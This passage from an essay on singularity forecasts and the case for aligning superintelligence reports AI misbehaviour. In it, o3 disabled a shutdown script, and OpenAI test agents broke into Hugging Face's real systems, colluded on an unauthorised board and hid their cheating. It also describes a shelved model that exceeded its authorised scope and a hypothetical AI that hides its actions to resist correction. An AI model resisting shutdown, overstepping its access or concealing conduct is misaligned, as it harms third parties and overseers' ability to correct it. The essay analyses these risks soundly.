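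Hardware missed Kurzweil's milestone. A popular graphics card that sold for about $700 in 2020 did around 3 × 10^13 ordinary-precision operations per second, so $1,000 of such hardware was more than two hundred times slower than his estimate for the brain. (The gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.) The software came from training on text, with little help from brain scans. Yet his 2029 prediction looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute chats took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under stricter rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. That bet and his prediction of a singularity in 2045 are both still open.

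Kurzweil has rated his wider forecasting record more highly than outside reviewers have. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86 per cent of them as correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong counted fewer than half as correct, and they rated his predictions for 2019 even lower.

### Vinge's window and Yudkowsky's deadline

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he also predicted that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. It is too early to judge whether he was right about this, because that depends on whether larger versions of the language models of 2023 lead to superintelligence.

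In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI and preferred 2005. The 2010 target was a deadline for building the AI before the nanotechnological war he feared, and he said it was not the most likely date. Critics sometimes count both dates as failed forecasts. He also allowed that AI and nanotechnology might develop more slowly, which they did.

Yudkowsky's plan failed. It called for a new programming language, an open-source AI architecture and an industry of volunteers and firms to fill it with content. He thought an institute with a couple of dozen staff could probably reach the singularity given unlimited time. By the 2001 revision he had dropped most of this in favour of a small private team. One guess holds up well. He expected AI to make money first by helping programmers write and debug software, because source code was its natural domain,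 and he expected the profits to pay for better AI.

### How people make forecasts now

The most influential method today extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can finish. The nonprofit METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours" because its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

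From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but in several readings from 2026 the recent doubling time was about four months. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. A model would manage year-long projects by the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, or by the spring of 2030 if it doubled every seven.

Even then the model would fail half the time on tasks with clear success criteria, and the curve doesn't show when such a model would become a superintelligence. Some forecasters use scenario models to estimate that date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines task horizons with equations for how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025) had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. A revised model in December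 2025 moved that to about 2034, and in April 2026 the group shortened its forecasts again. Each revision responded to real evidence, but the forecast moved back seven years and then partly forward again within twelve months, so the method isn't yet precise enough to plan around.

Other forecasters collect people's estimates. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences, the forecasting platform Metaculus pools estimates from anyone who takes part, and the Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts alongside "superforecasters", who have good records on geopolitical questions. The table gives median dates.

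| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | April 2026 | AI can replace all the programmers at an AI company | about mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures | April 2026 | The same | about mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
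| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

None of these events is superintelligence. They are milestones that most forecasters expect to come before it.

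Much of the spread comes from the wording. The two AI Impacts questions cover nearly the same thing, since an occupation is made of tasks, but the answers are 69 years apart. On Metaculus, weakly general AI has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, while the general system must also assemble a model car from instructions. Requirements of that kind add four years to the forecast. The institute's dates leave out the possibility that AGI will not exist before 2100. Its median expert gives only an 80 per cent chance that it will, so the date by which the panel would give even odds is later than 2050.

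Wording explains only part of the difference between these forecasts. AI Futures expects superintelligence within a few years of automated programming, whereas the institute's experts expect a lesser achievement in the middle of the century. This is the disagreement about λ and β again. Anyone who thinks automated research speeds itself up will expect the later milestones to arrive close together.

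Enthusiasts have a long record of predicting superintelligence too early, but more recently, seemingly cautious forecasters have predicted specific steps towards it too late. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI achieved this in July 2025. This autumn, superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each, would be solved before the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. One was solved within that time.

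### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies went from predicting the singularity to announcing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, began saying in January that it was here. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". In July Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports all three remarks.

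The three claims differ in strength. Hassabis's implies that superintelligence is still to come. Musk argued in the summer that AI was "already superhuman at many things", which is true, but superhuman ability at particular tasks, such as a pocket calculator's at arithmetic, is not superintelligence. He had also said in 2024 that AI would probably outdo the smartest human within two years, so he was in effect declaring his own forecast correct.

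Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the most developed argument. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X on 22 November. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians regard it as the most important open problem in their field.

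*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Wang concluded that models already had more raw intelligence than most jobs require but lacked context and practical knowledge. Two years of work on those gaps then produced strong coding and hacking abilities. Wang argued that the Riemann Hypothesis is harder than anything else people do, including AI research, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research and become superhuman at improving themselves. In his view, what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

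Musk went further in a post the same day, writing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*).

### Whether the proof holds

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Such a check can mislead if the code proves a slightly different statement from the one people care about, or relies on an unnoticed extra assumption.

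On 21 November, the day before Wang's post, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checking programs in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

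Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers the next day (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Some newspapers still described the result as unverified weeks later, largely because nobody had read and understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance and a two-year wait before it awards the prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In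 December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted the institute's president as saying that it had not decided how to treat work done with AI.

Some scholars deny that it is a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight, and the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from this one, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. This is a serious objection to the proof's value to mathematics, but it doesn't weaken Wang's argument, because a machine can be extremely capable without enlightening anyone. The mathematician Kit Yates gives a more accurate view of what the proof shows about AI's abilities. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember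 it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

Even the word "overtaken" needs some care. Alpöge says that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end, so a specialist and a model did the work together. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI, which his colleagues are still checking. If the proof holds, a person without AI has also solved the problem that Wang treats as beyond the rest of human achievement.

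### From a theorem to a superintelligence

Wang's argument is weakest where it generalizes from mathematics to everything else. Lean can check immediately, and with little compute, whether a step is valid, so a model can try a vast number of steps and keep the ones that work. No such checker exists for ideas about how to train a better model, so somebody has to test them by running experiments. Wang treats experimentation as a minor item among the remaining gaps, but it may be the bottleneck.

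Understanding AI says that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also gives a counterargument, which is that the mathematics of making models more efficient may resemble those problems more than wedding planning does. Yudkowsky takes the proof as a warning because people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A test chosen in advance is stronger evidence than one chosen afterwards, but this one still measures only mathematical ability.

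Wang also has an interest in the matter, though not an obvious one. The breakthrough came from a competitor, and Meta's models trail those of its rivals, as Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* points out. In a follow-up post that TheWrap reprints, he praised Mark Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend most of their computing power on customers instead of on self-improving AI. Such a shift would set Meta back less than the companies ahead of it. But he mainly argued that the industry should stop treating superintelligence as inevitable. After the post caused alarm, he repeated that "this path is not inevitable", according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026).

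### Whether the singularity has begun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity." The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects his reply and several others. Marcus is right, and whether the singularity has arrived depends on the definition used.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, Altman's statement is true but not very informative. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, does double faster than it used to. But a singularity in this sense has no moment when we enter it, and Kurzweil, who uses the word this way, still predicts it for 2045.

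Forecasts in mathematics have become unreliable. In October, Tao, one of the best-informed people in the field, suggested that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come around 2050. It came the next month, more than two decades early. But Vinge's event horizon is the point where forecasts fail because something more intelligent than people is shaping events, and people have made bad forecasts about AI since 1965 without that cause.

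Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing. If he is right, the feeling of being inside it is not evidence either way, and that feeling is most of what Altman offered. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He likened present models to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because they don't keep learning from their work.

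Most people would take the executives to mean an intelligence explosion, and the evidence for one falls short. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and run the computing infrastructure. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or a single jump. Marcus adds that people can still switch the machines off and that greed is the main reason they don't. OpenAI paused some of its training this year, which supports his first claim. Marcus also predicts that if there is ever a single moment that later generations call the singularity, it won't come this decade.

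Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, make a more technical objection in an article that DT Next carried. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A better model requires another training run, which people start and pay for. This is accurate, but it proves less than they suggest, because Good's machine designs a successor, and a model with fixed weights can help with that. Continued human control of the development process is better evidence against an intelligence explosion than fixed weights.

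They also reject the idea that AI could "surpass" human intelligence, because human and machine abilities can't be ranked on a single scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do. This is a strong objection to Wang's argument, which needs a single scale with the Riemann Hypothesis at the top. It is a weaker objection to the narrower version of Chalmers's argument, in which an intelligence explosion needs only the ability to do AI research.

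Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", but gave no argument. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race, so he could be expected to gain from excitement about AI, and his dismissal is at least not a sales pitch.

### Capability and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the world would change slowly even if AI capabilities advanced as quickly as the short forecasts predict. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and the much slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations reorganise around them. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came decades later, after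 owners had redesigned whole factories around a small motor for each machine.

Hospitals, courts and power grid operators have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires evidence of safety. On this view, benchmark scores are a poor guide to dates, and a capability that arrives soon may take decades to have its effects. This also explains how AI can advance in mathematics sooner than forecasters predicted while daily life stays much the same.

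Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also holds back capability. AI systems can learn many skills only through use. Self-driving cars, for example, needed years on real roads, and their makers could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

The blogger Scott Alexander and members of AI Futures replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots within a few years, and that a chatbot needs no new wiring or factory. Their more important argument was that an intelligence explosion would begin inside an AI company, which could use its own AI without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. By the time slow adoption elsewhere mattered, they argued, a superintelligence could help remove the obstacles.

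Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real computer systems during tests, though nobody running those systems had chosen to adopt the models.

In late 2025, people from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system, if built in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether AI can learn enough in the laboratory to reach that point or must first spend years learning from its mistakes outside it.

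## Why a superintelligence would need to be aligned

Early singularitarians saw little need for alignment. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky still wanted the singularity "as fast as possible", although he was no longer sure that a superintelligence would be ethical. He considered the possibility that superintelligences would have no reason to be fond of people and would break them up for spare atoms. In that case, he wrote, perhaps they would be right, and people who understood the issues equally well would agree. By the end of 2002 he had concluded that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone for no good reason, and that nobody, including him, yet knew how to give it the right ones.

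### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky told the story in a series of blog posts in 2008. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument behind his old belief. In 1997 he reasoned that life either has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision. If it does, people have failed to find it in thousands of years of trying, so they need a superintelligence to find it. He thought anyone who objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity was claiming either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, in which case building it wasn't wrong either.

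Yudkowsky had mistakenly assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would have to do it. He later saw that what people mean by "right" is different from an argument that could persuade every possible mind, and there may be no such argument.

His first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. As he recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. By his own logic their preference didn't count, but it gave them a reason to oppose his project, and he wanted one that nobody had reason to fight over. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and presumably didn't want to die. So he began to design a backup morality for an AI to use if it found no motives in pure logic, and for the first time he had to think about how a programmer would put a goal into a machine.

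He finally gave up the old belief while writing a science-fiction story about a device that produces a chosen outcome through a physical effect, without any mind. *My Naturalistic Awakening* explains that he had until then thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The imaginary device gave him a third case, and he saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". Such a process isn't inherently directed at any particular outcomes, so a programmer could put in any ranking of outcomes and the machine would steer towards the highest-ranked ones.

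Eliezer Yudkowsky later looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997. As far as the design made sense, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and wiped out humanity in the process. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says he realised he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to build anything. Before that, he had assumed that if humanity survived long enough, the singularity would happen and would be too intelligent to go wrong.

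Yudkowsky wrote down these memories six years later, and he warns that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the years. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. Another asked how much such a large mistake had lowered his confidence in his present views, which is a fair question given how firmly he has held both positions. His reversal is a reason to look at the argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

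### The argument in four steps

The argument for aligning a superintelligence before anyone builds it has four premises:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, it is useful to have power and resources and to keep running.
3. People don't know how to write down what they want, or how to train it into a system reliably.
4. Once a system is stronger than its makers, they can no longer correct their mistakes.

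The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that, with some caveats, "more or less any level" of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One caveat is that a very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal. The second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of "a wide range" of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made the case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In his example, even a chess-playing machine has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

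Suppose a health service tells a very capable AI to keep the number of patients waiting for surgery as low as possible. The AI fully understands that the doctors want healthy patients, but understanding their goal doesn't make the AI share it, and its own goal is still only to keep that number low.

Money, computing power, authority over hospitals and staying switched on would all help the AI lower the number. Even after the number reached zero, the AI would have more to do, because it could always make it a little more certain that the number would still be zero tomorrow.

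The number of patients on a surgical waiting list falls when surgeons do more operations, but it also falls when doctors stop referring patients, when the rules for joining the list become stricter, and when patients on the list die. A lower number is therefore not quite what anyone wanted. The health service can forbid every trick its staff think of, but a system much more intelligent than they are will think of others.

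Eventually the staff notice and try to change the goal. A new goal would mean a longer list by the AI's current measure, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change even if it doesn't hate anyone. If the AI is weaker than the staff, they switch it off and try again, but a stronger one will have foreseen this and hidden what it was doing until they could no longer stop it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out a similar argument that includes an intelligence explosion as a separate step. That step isn't necessary, because a system that overtook people gradually over thirty years would end up just as hard to correct, although people would have more time to notice what was wrong.

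### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer Horgan raised the common objection that superintelligent beings would surely see that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky answered that an action can be stupid given some goal, but a final goal can't be. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, the standard example in this field, has correctly worked out the answer to a different question from the one people ask when they wonder what they should do. He conceded that if moral internalism is true, so that nobody can grasp a moral truth without being moved by it, then all sufficiently advanced AIs will be nice, but he thinks this is improbable.

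The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a more technical objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But the claim that AI will escape human control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes between the premises, and at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

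The usual reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough to make a system dangerous. The waiting-list AI can defeat the hospital staff if it is better than they are at predicting people, persuading them and breaking into computers, which are all skills at finding means to a goal. A system might also be able to question its goals and still keep them, because it would judge them by the values it already had. Similarly, a scholar can explain a religious commandment perfectly without obeying it. This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that a real system's goals would stay fixed while it reflected on them, since people's goals often don't. Even if the system's goals did change, they wouldn't necessarily become more like human ones.

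Some people hope that sociability is part of intelligence. According to *Varieties of Doom*, human brains seem to have stopped growing when people became clever enough to think together in groups, so general intelligence may owe a lot to cooperation. The essay admits that this doesn't guarantee kindness, and that humans aren't kind to all other humans. Yudkowsky adds that cooperation is useful only between parties that can affect each other, so an AI strong enough to take people apart for their atoms would gain nothing by bargaining with them.

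The objections do not refute the first premise, but that premise is only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, not that one is likely.

### Whether most goals make power useful

Bostrom argued that nearly any agent would seek, among other things, to survive, preserve its goals, become more intelligent and acquire more resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires and working out which choices it would tend to prefer. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, and keep more options open, but no such bias towards the other things Bostrom listed. He concluded that Bostrom's thesis gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

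But developers train AI systems to complete long, ambitious tasks, because customers pay for that, rather than choosing goals at random. Money, access and time nearly always help with such tasks. An agent that prefers to keep its options open will also often seek power. Still, Gallow's result is a good reason to distrust the claim that almost any goal leads to a takeover. Yudkowsky himself told Horgan that he expected "partial but not total convergence", and that someone who understood the possible designs well enough could pick out a mind that didn't want to hurt people.

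It is also unclear which systems have the kind of goals that matter here. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko described a program that switches a tiny world back and forth between states A and B forever. It ranks neither state above the other, so it isn't steering towards anything. Another reader replied that it could be maximizing a preference for alternation. Roko answered that if preferences can cover whole histories, then anything counts as maximizing something, and the word is uninformative. Roko was right about this. The second premise applies only to systems that would look for another route if someone blocked the first one. An agent that works on a software project for days has to do this, while a chatbot that answers a single question hardly does.

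Some evidence comes from tests. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down the computer partway through. In many runs the model disabled the script. Nobody had told it to stay on, but staying on helped it finish, as the premise predicts. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later examined the same setup and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that the model had misinterpreted an ambiguous instruction and had no general drive to survive.

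### Whether training gives models human values

Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the third premise with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The comparison fits a machine whose programmers write down its goal, and most of the early literature was written with such a machine in mind. Language models instead learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they pick up a good deal of what people value.

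In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was what people wanted about as well as most people could. For example, it would classify letting patients die to shorten a waiting list as something nobody wants. Barnett concluded that putting human values into a form a computer can use had turned out to be much easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected.

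They replied that they had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it act on them. This distinction is sound, since the first premise already assumes an AI that understands what people want and pursues something else. But Barnett's point also has practical value, because developers can use a model that judges well to train another, which they couldn't do if no machine understood the question. The method works only as long as the second model can't fool the first.

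The Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, objects instead that the idea of misalignment is incoherent. People call a model misaligned when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon, and also when it disobeys an order and hacks a website to find an answer. Humans also have no single will for a model to be aligned with. Even "don't kill people" is controversial, because armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people.

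The magazine is right that "alignment" covers two problems, and that a perfectly obedient AI raises the question of whom it should obey. But the four-step argument needs very little agreement about values. The health service's staff could disagree about everything from abortion to parking charges and still agree that the AI shouldn't shorten the waiting list by killing patients.

### Whether people could step in

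The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues combine this with similar replies into what they call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and let it gain access to terrible weapons. They could refuse at each stage and still switch it off at the end.

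Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that a superintelligence would protect people because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make oxygen. Eric Schmidt, who then chaired Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that if an AI tried to exterminate people, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, though mainly about people who misuse AI.

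Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on any checkpoint after the first underestimates what a superintelligence could do. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause a disaster. The first checkpoint, the decision not to build it, would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. But models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

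The reply that a superintelligence could get around any obstacle follows largely from defining it as a system that beats people at practically everything. But intelligence alone can't mine copper or build a chip factory. As long as the AI needs people for such work, killing them would also end the AI, so Richards and his co-authors identify a real protection. It would last until robots could do the work, and an AI that understood this could behave well until then.

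OpenAI has paused some of its own training over safety, which also weakens the objection about cooperation. But so far companies have paused only temporarily, and only after something had gone wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

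This looks a lot like the waiting-list example. The agents had a narrow goal that sounded harmless, and they gained unauthorized access because it was useful. They also broke explicit instructions and covered up their cheating.

The Breakthrough Journal attributes the same events to poor engineering. In its account, the agents had learned these tactics in training, which rewarded them for undetected cheating and for hiding it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a badly secured sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running risky software). It had also deliberately turned off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The article finds little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", and adds that every prominent incident has involved models in training or under tests designed to find their limits. The article claims no special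 expertise in AI, but its description of how training rewards cheating is standard.

The two readings are compatible, because weak security explains how the agents got out and the rewards in training explain why they tried. Rewarding a model for undetected cheating is the kind of failure that the third premise predicts, so the engineering account supports that premise. The argument also does not depend on volition or consciousness, since an optimization process in Yudkowsky's sense has neither.

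But the break-in tells us little about the fourth premise, because these agents were not stronger than their makers, who found out and contained them. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. This partly answers Schmidt's question, since people did notice, though it is less reassuring that the victim noticed before the developer did.

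In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A sceptic can call this an ordinary product defect, and testing did catch it before release. Someone who accepts the four premises will point out that the defect was a tendency to exceed its authority, and that it was still there in a model that OpenAI had built after the break-in became public or was preparing for release at about that time. Outsiders can't tell how serious the behaviour was because they haven't seen the tests.

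### Why experts disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from less than 1 per cent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates the reasons for such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

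Field asked participants how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. He then gave each participant one of four short texts at random and asked about the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
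| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that they could switch off a bad system, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have drives for self-preservation and wanted more caution. The two groups disagreed largely about the second and fourth premises.

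Many respondents didn't know the technical form of the argument, called instrumental convergence. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew the safety literature worried more. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought they could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

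Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The cause may also run the other way, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field's experiment is the best test of his suggestion. Reading a short extract of warnings barely changed anyone's mind, although that may be too little to do so.

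He also draws on the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who start from the systems they know and ask which faults will get worse, and philosophers, who start from the most advanced system they can imagine and reason backwards. Someone who takes the engineering approach sees Hugging Face as a sandbox that needs fixing, while someone who takes the philosophical approach sees it as an early version of the waiting-list AI.

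### The case for not building it

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. If the third premise describes a research problem that people can solve in time, they should solve it and then build superintelligence; otherwise, they shouldn't build it.

Yudkowsky now holds the second view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the renamed Singularity Institute, argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training selects for good behaviour during training, but the resulting system may have different goals. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without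 monitoring.

This is Yudkowsky's second reversal. In his 2016 interview with Horgan, he did not think any law could delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. The most capable models now need huge data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers, and inspectors could find and count the data centres and chips. If training becomes much cheaper, inspectors will no longer be able to do this, so the book also proposes outlawing research into more efficient training methods.

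The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for less, because its prohibition would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. That allowed people who disagree about much else to sign it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, and the responses to Field's survey give little reason to expect agreement soon.

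Yudkowsky himself made one of the best arguments against a ban, in the *Principles*. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and delaying superintelligence would condemn many people now living to die of old age. That is about 55 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who takes the four premises seriously will think the risk is far larger than that. But a delay will reduce the risk only if people use the time to learn how to align a superintelligence, or if the ban holds.

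## How the singularity movement led to alignment research

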